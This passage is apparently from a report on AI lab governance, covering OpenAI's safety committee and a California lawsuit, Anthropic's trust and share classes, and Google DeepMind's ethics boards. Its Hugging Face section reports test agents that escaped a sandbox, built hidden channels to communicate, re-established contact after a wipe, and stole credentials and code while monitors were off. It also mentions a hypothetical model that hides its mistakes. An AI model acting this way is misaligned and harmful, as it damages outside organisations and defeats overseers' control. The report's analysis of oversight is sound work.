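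The company's first yearly report should answer some of these questions. It had not appeared by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain published its assessment, but the first year did not end until late October. The critics want the report to explain when the committee used its powers, what staff it has and what counts as a safety decision. The agreements require the report only to show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without explaining any of this.

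### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports:

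- **12 May:** Agents that should have been isolated from each other start to use an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. A team notices during May but doesn't understand the significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the message board.
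- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate.
- **Weekend of 11 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face, carrying out over 17,000 individual actions.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.

The committee's power to halt a release did not help here, because the models had not been released. But its remit also includes safety practices in developing models, so it covered the tests. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Either the committee lacked the information it needed, or it was told and apparently let the tests continue.

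No one could reasonably expect part-time directors to follow every test, but they could have asked whether OpenAI was monitoring its most dangerous ones. OpenAI has systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it has admitted that they were not running on these evaluations. If the directors had asked about this at any meeting in the spring, they might have exposed the gap.

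OpenAI has called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". It has promised new safeguards, paused some of its training and said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, which suggests that the whole industry was careless about testing and that the causes go beyond OpenAI's structure. But OpenAI had a committee with a duty to the mission alone, and Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

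### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation, and he says it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face had discovered the attack.

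Bonta's lawsuit relies on public nuisance law, which a state can use to stop a factory from poisoning a town's air, and on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Neither is charity law, so he could have sued a company without a charitable mission on the same grounds.

He has good practical reasons for this choice. Under charity law, he would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, and courts usually defer to directors who acted in good faith. In a nuisance case, he can focus on the danger to the public and ask the court to order OpenAI to remove it. The unfair competition law also allows him to seek civil penalties. If he wins, he may do more for safety than the restructuring agreements have done so far, but the court may never have to consider whether OpenAI kept those agreements.

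Bonta is also suing a charity whose assets he has a duty to protect. Any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of money meant for its mission, while a penalty on the company would fall on all its shareholders, including the Foundation. He could still bring a separate claim that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty. For that he would need to know what the Safety and Security Committee had heard and done before July, and he complains that OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

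## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity has ever controlled Anthropic, so no attorney general has a special duty to protect its mission. Anthropic relies instead on its legal form, the public benefit corporation, and on a group of trustees who choose most of its directors. The legal form is much more common than the trustee arrangement. More than 40 American states have adopted some version of the public benefit corporation since the early 2010s, and thousands of companies use it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Fewer than two dozen of those companies trade on a stock exchange.

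### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Directors must balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the named benefit, but the statute doesn't set how much weight each should get. If a new product would earn $5 billion and put thousands of translators out of work, the directors could give the translators' interests a lot of weight or very little.

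The law gives directors good protection even if they strike a poor balance. Their decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If they read a report that a model may help people write computer viruses, discuss it for an afternoon and release the model anyway, a judge who would have waited must still accept their decision. They would have less protection if they had not read the report. Owning shares is not in itself a conflict of interest, unless it would also be one in an ordinary company. A director with billions of dollars in stock can therefore usually vote on whether to delay a release, even if the delay would lower the share price.

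The mission does not give the directors a duty to members of the public, even when the mission is to benefit humanity. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue the company on other grounds, such as negligence, but not because the directors neglected the public benefit.

At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a report on how it has promoted the benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. The directors choose the objectives and standards themselves, so a company with modest ones can report excellent results. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report or use an outside standard, though it may commit to doing so in its certificate or bylaws. B Corp certification, which people often confuse with the legal form, involves an outside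 body and fixed criteria.

### Who may sue

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests, and they need enough shares. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The difference is huge for a company worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation expected for Anthropic in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*:

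- **Before listing,** plaintiffs would need shares worth $30 billion. Even an Anthropic co-founder, with about 240 million shares or roughly 1.4% of the company, would have needed an ally.
- **After listing,** they need $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is 24,097 shares, or about 0.00013% of the company.

The listing therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of 15,000. A small foundation that thinks Anthropic is neglecting safety could now afford the stake needed to sue, and so could a hedge fund that thinks it spends too much on safety. In either case, the court would still judge the directors by the same lenient standard. If the shareholders sued on the company's behalf, as they usually do in such cases, they would generally have to show that they owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision.

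Public benefit corporation law is more useful to directors who want to pursue a mission than to outsiders who want to force them to. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who defends this corporate form, told HeadTopics that it lets companies that are sincere about their missions pursue them "without fear of being sued".

### Leaving the form, and selling the company

Elon Musk's AI company xAI also began as a public benefit corporation, according to HeadTopics, but has reportedly given up that status. If it has, the change would illustrate how little the status protects a mission from the people who control the company. It would not show that xAI had become less careful, because the status never required it to take any particular precaution.

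Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. The original statute gave shareholders appraisal rights, which let them demand a fair price for their shares after certain changes to the certificate. The current statute has neither those rights nor a special vote requirement for giving up the status. Under the ordinary rule, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the votes approve it. A founder with most of the votes and a friendly board could probably drop the status within days. This would be harder at Anthropic, because directors chosen by its trustees would normally have to propose the change and its founders would have to vote for it.

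An AI company's status as a public benefit corporation would make the most practical difference in a sale. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed Musk's plans for the company against the price he offered. An AI company's directors could likewise recommend a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the safety team. The shareholders could still vote that bid down and replace the directors at the next election.

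Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders) or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This is mainly because of how Anthropic has divided up its votes, and any company could divide its votes the same way without being a public benefit corporation.

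### The trustees and the five classes of shares

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic says the trust is meant to help ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals as a public benefit corporation. The trustees are supposed to be independent, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The ban on a financial interest keeps them from profiting when the share price rises, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a fee for their work. The trustees choose new trustees. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians".

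Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

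The trustees' power comes from a single Class T share, one of five kinds of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
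| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trustees have no vote on general matters and don't manage the company. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and can only choose directors who might do so.

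The founders' extra votes are newer than the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have such votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can normally direct all 50.1%. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to a summary of the final prospectus by the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026). If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, so the public in effect decides. For example, if six founders remained and split three to three, and 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would also count for it.

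### Seven directors and a delayed model

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trustees elect three directors and nominate a fourth, but a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule that nomination, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders' 50.1% of the vote decides those elections if a majority of the founders agree. The trust's majority on the board therefore depends on one director whom the founders have some power to reject.

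Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $6 billion in its first three months. Tests suggest that the model sometimes hides its mistakes, and some directors want to spend those three months testing it further. If all four directors chosen by the trust vote to wait, they win four to three, and they could dismiss the chief executive if he released the model anyway. The founders' 50.1% would not help them at this point, because it counts only in shareholder votes.

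But the trustees can't tell the directors how to vote. A director they chose for her independence might conclude that the tests are good enough. If she voted with the founders' three directors, the company would release the model. The trustees could then remove her, but if the founders' committee helped to keep out a successor, the board would be split three against three.

A motion fails on a tie, so the effect of a tied board vote would depend on the company's procedure. A tie would delay a model's release if managers needed the board's approval, but not if they could release the model unless the board voted to stop them. Requiring board approval to release dangerous models might therefore do as much for safety as another seat on the board.

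If the founders lost a vote, they could get rid of the trust. This would require the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A single founder who agreed with the trustees could prevent it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees and neutralise their control. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares presumably matter here, because in an ordinary shareholder vote the founders would already have a majority without the employees.

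NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average. If news of a delay cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose over $4 million on paper. Many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and some would surely support a delay they thought justified, but the trustees would have to convince employees who had a large financial reason to oppose it.

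A vote to dissolve the trust would also take time, since a listed company usually needs weeks to organise one, and a public fight over a dangerous model would embarrass the founders. The trustees' directors could therefore probably win a delay of a few months if all four held firm, but they would probably lose a long conflict with founders who were united and had the staff behind them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Anthropic listed its shares in the week of the third anniversary of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, when a revolt by employees helped to defeat a board with full legal power. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, whatever votes their Class E shares carry.

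### Who could override the trust before, and who will control Anthropic later

Anthropic set up the trust so that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's legal designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The
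 paper calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

The terms remained unpublished, which made it difficult to judge how much the trust could do. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay first published on AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. The criticism was fair, because if Amazon, Google and a few funds had held enough votes for the supermajority, for example, the trustees would have been independent only as long as those investors tolerated them.

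Under the listing rules, abolishing the trust now takes the consent of every co-founder, so outside investors can't do it alone, however many shares they buy. This better protects the trust from Anthropic's investors but gives its founders more power. It is an improvement if the founders are less likely than the investors to want an unsafe release, which is probably true for now.

The Class F share begins to expire once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it after another 450 days. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth departure. As long as three founders remain, they would still control 50.1% of the votes, and two of them would presumably be enough for a majority.

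After that, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust's share does not expire, so the trustees would keep their majority and become the most powerful group at Anthropic. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. An investor might then need three annual elections to replace the shareholders' directors, and would still not have a majority.

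KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone with no duty to the mission acquires the Class T share. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a sensible precaution, but those provisions would then offer little more than the weak protection of Delaware law.

### The listing and the founders' wealth

Investors had accepted most of this by 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock of a public benefit corporation. Instead, Anthropic raised its price from the $70–78 it first proposed to $83, and increased the main offering from 825 million to 980 million shares. The shares fell below $83 within days, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the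 money is going?*, but the market was turbulent and there were worries about the cost of AI, so the fall is weak evidence about the governance.

Investors are used to having few votes in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Anthropic is unusual mainly because it has given the board majority to people who own no shares in it.

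Each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what a founder would personally lose if a model were delayed. If the delay cut the share price by 10%, a founder's stake would lose $2 billion, but only $400 million of that would come from the part the founder meant to keep. The rest would come from future donations, and a founder who hoped to cure diseases with that money might also care about losing it.

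Founders of listed companies often lose votes when they give away shares, but Anthropic's founders do not, because their votes come from the Class F share. They can therefore keep their pledges without weakening their control of the company, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away as much as 98%. This removes a reason to put off giving, but it also means that people with a very small financial stake could one day outvote everyone else.

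Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The shares are Class N, which carry no votes, so the fund can't influence decisions about safety. The fund will be worth more if Anthropic does well, so anyone who cares about the fund's causes has a reason to hope the company grows, as with the OpenAI Foundation.

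### What Anthropic told investors about their returns

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that they might lose money for the sake of the mission, because its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company might delay or abandon opportunities even if this hurt shareholders in the near term.

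These warnings have some value, because they make it difficult for shareholders to claim they weren't told if Anthropic holds back a profitable model. But companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a statement that Anthropic may sacrifice returns doesn't commit it to doing so or show that it will.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic is less willing to admit a conflict, describing its culture as one in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". They sometimes are, since customers don't want a model that deletes their files, but if they always were, Anthropic would hardly need trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. One could defend this as ordinary tact towards investors,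 but shareholders who think they bought a normal business may be angrier when it stops behaving like one.

### How far the arrangement protects the mission

The best argument for the trust is that its members would lose nothing if Anthropic earned less. At most companies, everyone with the power to stop a product has shares, a salary that depends on the managers, or both. A trustee without shares can decide whether a delay that would cost Anthropic $6 billion is justified without weighing any loss of their own.

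Fried and Reiter object that people without a stake may also make bad decisions, because they don't bear the consequences. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to preserve the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee, since they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter believe OpenAI's board did much the same in 2023, since several people who cared about safety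 later left to found competitors.

The objection rests on only two cases, and part of what went wrong at OpenAI was that the directors explained themselves so badly. Still, it is a useful warning that trustees can damage a mission by defending it clumsily. In May 2026, before the listing, Fried and Reiter expected Anthropic to avoid this because investors could dismiss the trustees, which would make the trustees cautious. Investors can no longer do that on their own, and the trustees must now worry about the founders instead. Fried has since described the trust as "watered down", according to The Irish Times.

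Supporters can also point out that public shareholders can't outvote the founders while the Class F share lasts, even if all of them want an early release. Anthropic has about $250 billion after the listing, so it won't need to ask them for more money soon.

However, not every shareholder wants faster growth. Mark Levine, the comptroller of New York City, told HeadTopics that the structure gives the public no way to hold Anthropic accountable through shareholder activism. Activist shareholders raised concerns at Meta's annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. If a board can shut out impatient investors, it can also shut out investors who see a danger before the managers do. Anthropic's shareholders can still submit proposals and embarrass the company, but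 they can't win a vote the founders oppose.

That leaves a great deal of power with seven people. Seven founders are arguably safer than one, especially as four must agree on ordinary votes and all seven on ending the trust. The group left OpenAI together and has stayed united since, which suggests that they take their purpose seriously, but also that they rarely disagree. The chief executive and the president, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. She also chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust, which was meant to make the board more independent.

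The breadth of the mission is another weakness. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told HeadTopics that what counts as socially responsible AI is "just really contestable". Anthropic could answer that trustees who can replace directors are a better safeguard than a precise definition, which is a good answer if the trustees know what to look for. The trustees could strengthen this answer by publishing what they expect of the directors they appoint, for example that no model be released until outsiders have tested it.

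The trustees' expertise is harder to defend. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the subjects they should know about, yet the four in office came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. In their defence, the trustees choose directors and don't test models, so judging people well may matter more than technical skill. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security, so he is used to assessing technical claims from outside his own field. But when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, somebody has to know which of them to believe. The trustees could strengthen their expertise considerably by giving the empty seat to a specialist in AI safety.

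The directors would not necessarily make up for what the trustees lack. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience with products that can kill people if the tests are wrong. But both men depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what its own tests found. The trustees are one step further away, because they don't run the company and must judge the directors' work largely from outside. If managers described a dangerous result as a minor one, the directors might approve the release in good faith, and the trustees would have no reason to replace them.

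## Ethics boards inside a parent company: Google and DeepMind

An internal ethics board is a group that a company sets up to advise it on whether its research and products are acceptable. Unlike a board of directors, it has only the powers the company gives it, and the parent company can normally dissolve it. Its members usually can't replace anyone, whereas Anthropic's trustees can at least replace directors who neglect the mission.

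Some ethics boards could still be powerful. Suppose a carmaker's ethics board doubts that new self-driving software is safe. Four things would help it:

- a legal veto, so that the carmaker can't sell the software without the board's consent
- its own information, such as crash data straight from the engineers instead of a summary by the sales managers
- the right to publish its findings without the carmaker's permission
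- members the carmaker can't remove, so that managers can't replace two doubters the week before the decision

A board that can only publish its findings may still embarrass the company into waiting. A veto is less useful if the board lacks good information, because the board will probably approve whatever looks safe in the managers' summary.

Google's history offers four cases, including two that concern other ways of checking the company from within.

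| Case | Legal veto | Own information | Published findings | Secure members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| The separate legal structure DeepMind sought until 2021 | Possible | Likely | Unknown | Possible |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | No | No | Google planned a summary | No |
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 | No | Yes, as employees | Only with Google's approval | No |

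### The board DeepMind's founders asked for

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Peter Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843. That is about half the cap OpenAI later set on its first investors' returns. Hustad reported in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* that the deal included an ethics board. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the agreement also ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

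Outsiders never learned enough about the board to judge it. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and what it discussed, and received one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential because it was internal. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, has written that the board met once, informally, in 2015, the year before Hassabis's statement, and that the company then effectively abandoned it.

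Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the members' names or the number of meetings, though it is reasonable for discussions of unfinished research.

Futurism, summarising the 1843 article, describes an ethics board that Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google, controlled. That might have helped DeepMind resist misuse of its technology by Google. But it would not have protected against mistakes by DeepMind, since the founders would have been judging their own research.

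### The bid for a separate legal structure

The founders later sought a stronger safeguard. Their proposals included a legal structure that nonprofit groups use and, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a partial spin-out. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Slashdot, 2021), quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would instead review DeepMind's research and its uses.

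Depending on its terms, a separate legal entity might have passed all four tests, because its directors would have had legal powers and access to its records. The replacement board could hardly have acted as a check on Google, since most of its members worked there.

Google's refusal isn't surprising, because it had paid for DeepMind and financed it for seven years, and its directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were giving up control. DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold the company and while they still needed Google's money, whereas OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge before they took investors' money. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. The fund might have strengthened his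 position if it had made enough money, but DeepMind remained dependent on Google.

Hassabis has since played down the loss. Kirsch quotes him as saying that safety "isn't about governance structures" and that he decided to put the energy spent on the negotiations into building trust. He has a point, because OpenAI's charity had full legal control in 2023 and its dismissal of Sam Altman still didn't last. But trust between executives lasts only as long as they keep their jobs and influence, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind in August 2026.

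### An advisory council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. The members included a philosopher, a former diplomat, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation and the head of a drone company.

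The behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within a week, saying that the council was not the right forum for such questions. Google employees petitioned for the removal of Kay Coles James, the Heritage Foundation's president, over her views on immigration and LGBTQ rights. Mobile World Live reports that some commentators also objected to the drone company's links to the US military. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

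The council had apparently not yet met when Google dissolved it, so unwelcome advice was not the reason. Its critics, who included Google's own staff, objected more to its members than to its lack of power. If Google had been unable to remove anyone, it could not have met the petitioners' demand even if it had agreed with them. Secure seats protect bad appointees as well as good ones, so it matters who appoints them. Google chose all eight members itself. If universities or professional bodies had nominated some of them, critics might have found it harder to dismiss the council as Google's own selection.

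### Timnit Gebru's departure

Employees can also act as a check on a company if their job is to study the harm its products may do. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the ethics of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and help run search engines and digital assistants. Google asked her to withdraw it, according to Fortune (2020).

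Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, told staff that Gebru had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google's internal review took two weeks. AI News (2021) reports that he also accused her of submitting it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He said that the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication, and that Google accepted Gebru's resignation after she threatened to leave unless it met several conditions.

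Gebru said she had asked Google to discuss how it had handled the review and to guarantee that the same thing would not happen again, and had said she would leave after a transition period if it did not. Google instead ended her employment at once, citing an email she had sent to an internal mailing list, according to another Fortune (2020) article. According to Vice, Google had approved the paper internally before she submitted it, and her manager, Samy Bengio, did not know of any resignation.

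Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned, but they agree that Google asked her to withdraw the paper. Dean may have been right about the deadline, and a company has good reason to check its employees' papers for trade secrets. But he also rejected the paper on quality, which the conference could judge for itself. Google had a commercial interest in how the public saw the technology, and it could stop the paper and dismiss her.

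More than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter that called the episode "unprecedented research censorship", according to NDTV (2020). David Baker, an engineering director, resigned after 16 years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had to accept responsibility for the unhappy departure of a prominent Black woman, but he did not call it a dismissal. Gebru later founded her own research institute. Her former colleagues could still study Google's models, but they now knew that a dispute over publication might end with their leaving the company.

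### Principles that Google could rewrite

Google's AI Principles came out of a protest in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google gave up the work, and Pichai then published a list of applications that the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. These constraints were much more specific than a mission to benefit humanity.

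On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). An engineer could have checked a proposed project against the old list fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge what level of oversight is "appropriate".

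Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, according to Fortune (2025). They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments, including their armed forces, but a weaker one for dropping the limit on surveillance, because that limit would not have stopped Google from helping a government that respected international norms.

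Google didn't need anyone's consent to make the change, and it didn't have to notify an attorney general first, as OpenAI's nonprofit must before a change of mission. US Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter that the company's blog post hardly mentioned the deletions and used vague language instead. Hassabis later said that nothing about the principles had changed, but Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, points out that Hassabis had announced the changes himself.

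Still, the old list was useful to Google's critics while it lasted. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, 5% of the staff, cited the principles in a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. They also asked for a new internal body to prevent military use of their technology, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Google replied that it complied with its principles, though some employees said their leaders had given no meaningful response. Critics can use a company's promise for years even if the company can withdraw it alone, but they can rely on it least when the company most wants to break it.

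In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes the deal as having no restrictions on these uses, which seems too strong if the contract contains the reported terms. But Google can see little of what happens on a classified network, so it would struggle to enforce those terms.

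Turner had sought stronger terms, sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, Turner says, never got back to him. Google has said it was receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Turner resigned in June, and Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google told the BBC it reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI principles. That assurance is weaker now that Google has removed the ban on weapons.

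The contract's value probably doesn't explain Google's decision, since such deals were worth up to $200 million for each company, a small sum for Google. Google might have lost more by refusing, because the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused similar terms. OpenAI also signed, although a charity controls it, which gives some support to Lévesque's doubt that different corporate structures lead to different conduct.

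Google's staff had less influence than in 2018. Just over 600 of nearly 195,000 employees, about 0.3%, signed the letter against the deal, and Google signed the contract within hours. At OpenAI in 2023, about 95% of the staff threatened to leave. The 2014 promise about military use did not stop the deal either. The founders who obtained it were probably the only people who could have enforced it, and one of them, Hassabis, now worked for Google.

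### Who oversees Google DeepMind in 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis, who has proposed an outside standards body for frontier developers, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google still owns DeepMind, so the chairmanship does not give him the powers of an independent company's board.

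Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to find dangers in new models. An argument for the move is that reviewers outside DeepMind no longer answer to the people who build the models. But they may now answer to executives whose job is to defend Google's interests before governments, and they may hear about problems later.

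Google DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework, a published set of rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Google can revise it alone, as it did the AI Principles. No outside ethics board is publicly known to have a veto over DeepMind's models. The directors of Alphabet, Google's parent and an ordinary for-profit company, have final legal authority.

### What a profitable parent can protect

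Google's ownership also has an advantage. Google's other businesses can support DeepMind's research, so DeepMind's leaders don't have to persuade new investors every year that it will pay. According to TBPN Digest, OpenAI, by contrast, does not expect to break even until 2030, and most of its users pay nothing. A laboratory in that position may find it harder to spend years on a scientific problem or to delay a product.

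The best evidence for this argument is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A protein's shape helps determine what it does in the body, so good predictions can help biologists understand diseases and design drugs. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. A young company that needed sales within two years would probably have struggled to justify the project.

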